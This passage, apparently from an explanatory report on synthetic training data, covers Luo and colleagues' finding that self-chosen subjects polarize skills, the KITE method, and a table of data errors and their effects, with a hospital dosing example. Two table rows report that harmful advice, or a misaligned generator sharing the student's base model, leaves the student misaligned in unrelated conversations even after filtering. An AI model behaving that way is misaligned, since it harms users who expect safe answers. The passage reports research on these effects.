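To find out where the losses were, Luo and colleagues used a model from educational testing. It assumes that a student with all the skills a question requires will answer correctly unless it slips, and that a student lacking any of them can only guess. The researchers used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills Llama 3 8B had before and after training on generated data. On grade-school mathematics, it improved at questions about money, where it was already strong, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. They call this a "polarization of competence". The details are uncertain because a language model assigned the skills to the questions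 and no expert checked them.

A likely cause is that a model left to choose its own subjects writes mostly about what it does well. KITE counters this by asking for questions on the skills the model lacks. It then samples several answers to each question and measures how much their meanings differ, giving more weight to the answers the model considers likely. It drops the questions with the least disagreement, because the model has little to learn from them or is confidently wrong. It also drops those with the most disagreement, which are probably too hard for the model. This is nearly the reverse of a self-consistency filter. KITE can keep questions the model answers inconsistently because another model supplies the answers used for training.

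When Luo and colleagues left out the search for weak skills, Llama 3 8B's average fell from 45.2% to 43.2%, no better than before training. With the full method, Llama 3.2 3B kept improving over nine rounds, but by less each time. Choosing the subjects deliberately thus affects both a dataset's coverage and whether later models improve, even if most of the answers are right.

### Which errors matter for which outcome

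How much a faulty answer matters depends on what the student model is meant to gain from the data. The first row below has the most evidence, from several teams and model families. The third rests on a few controlled studies, mostly with small models.

| What is wrong with the data | What it does to the student |
|---|---|
| A slip in otherwise sound reasoning | Little or no loss of reasoning ability |
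| Reasoning that is wrong throughout | Lower scores, and eventually worse than no training |
| Facts the student does not know, true or false | More false statements about other things, especially after long training |
| A large share of harmful advice | Misaligned behaviour in unrelated conversations |
| A misaligned generator with the same base model as the student | Misaligned behaviour, even after filtering |
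| Subjects left to the generator over several rounds | Weak skills get weaker |

A hospital training a model to calculate doses from a patient's weight could keep a training solution with a small arithmetic error, provided that a calculator does the final calculation in practice. It should be much stricter about errors in the recommended dose per kilogram, because the model cannot work out that figure by reasoning.

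None of these experiments tested missing warnings, the fault that would worry a pharmacist most. If tuning mainly teaches a way of answering, a student model could easily learn to leave out warnings, and it would then omit them even for drugs that never appeared in the data. The hospital could test this by training two copies of a small model on the same answers, with the warnings removed from one set, and asking both about drugs that neither set covers.
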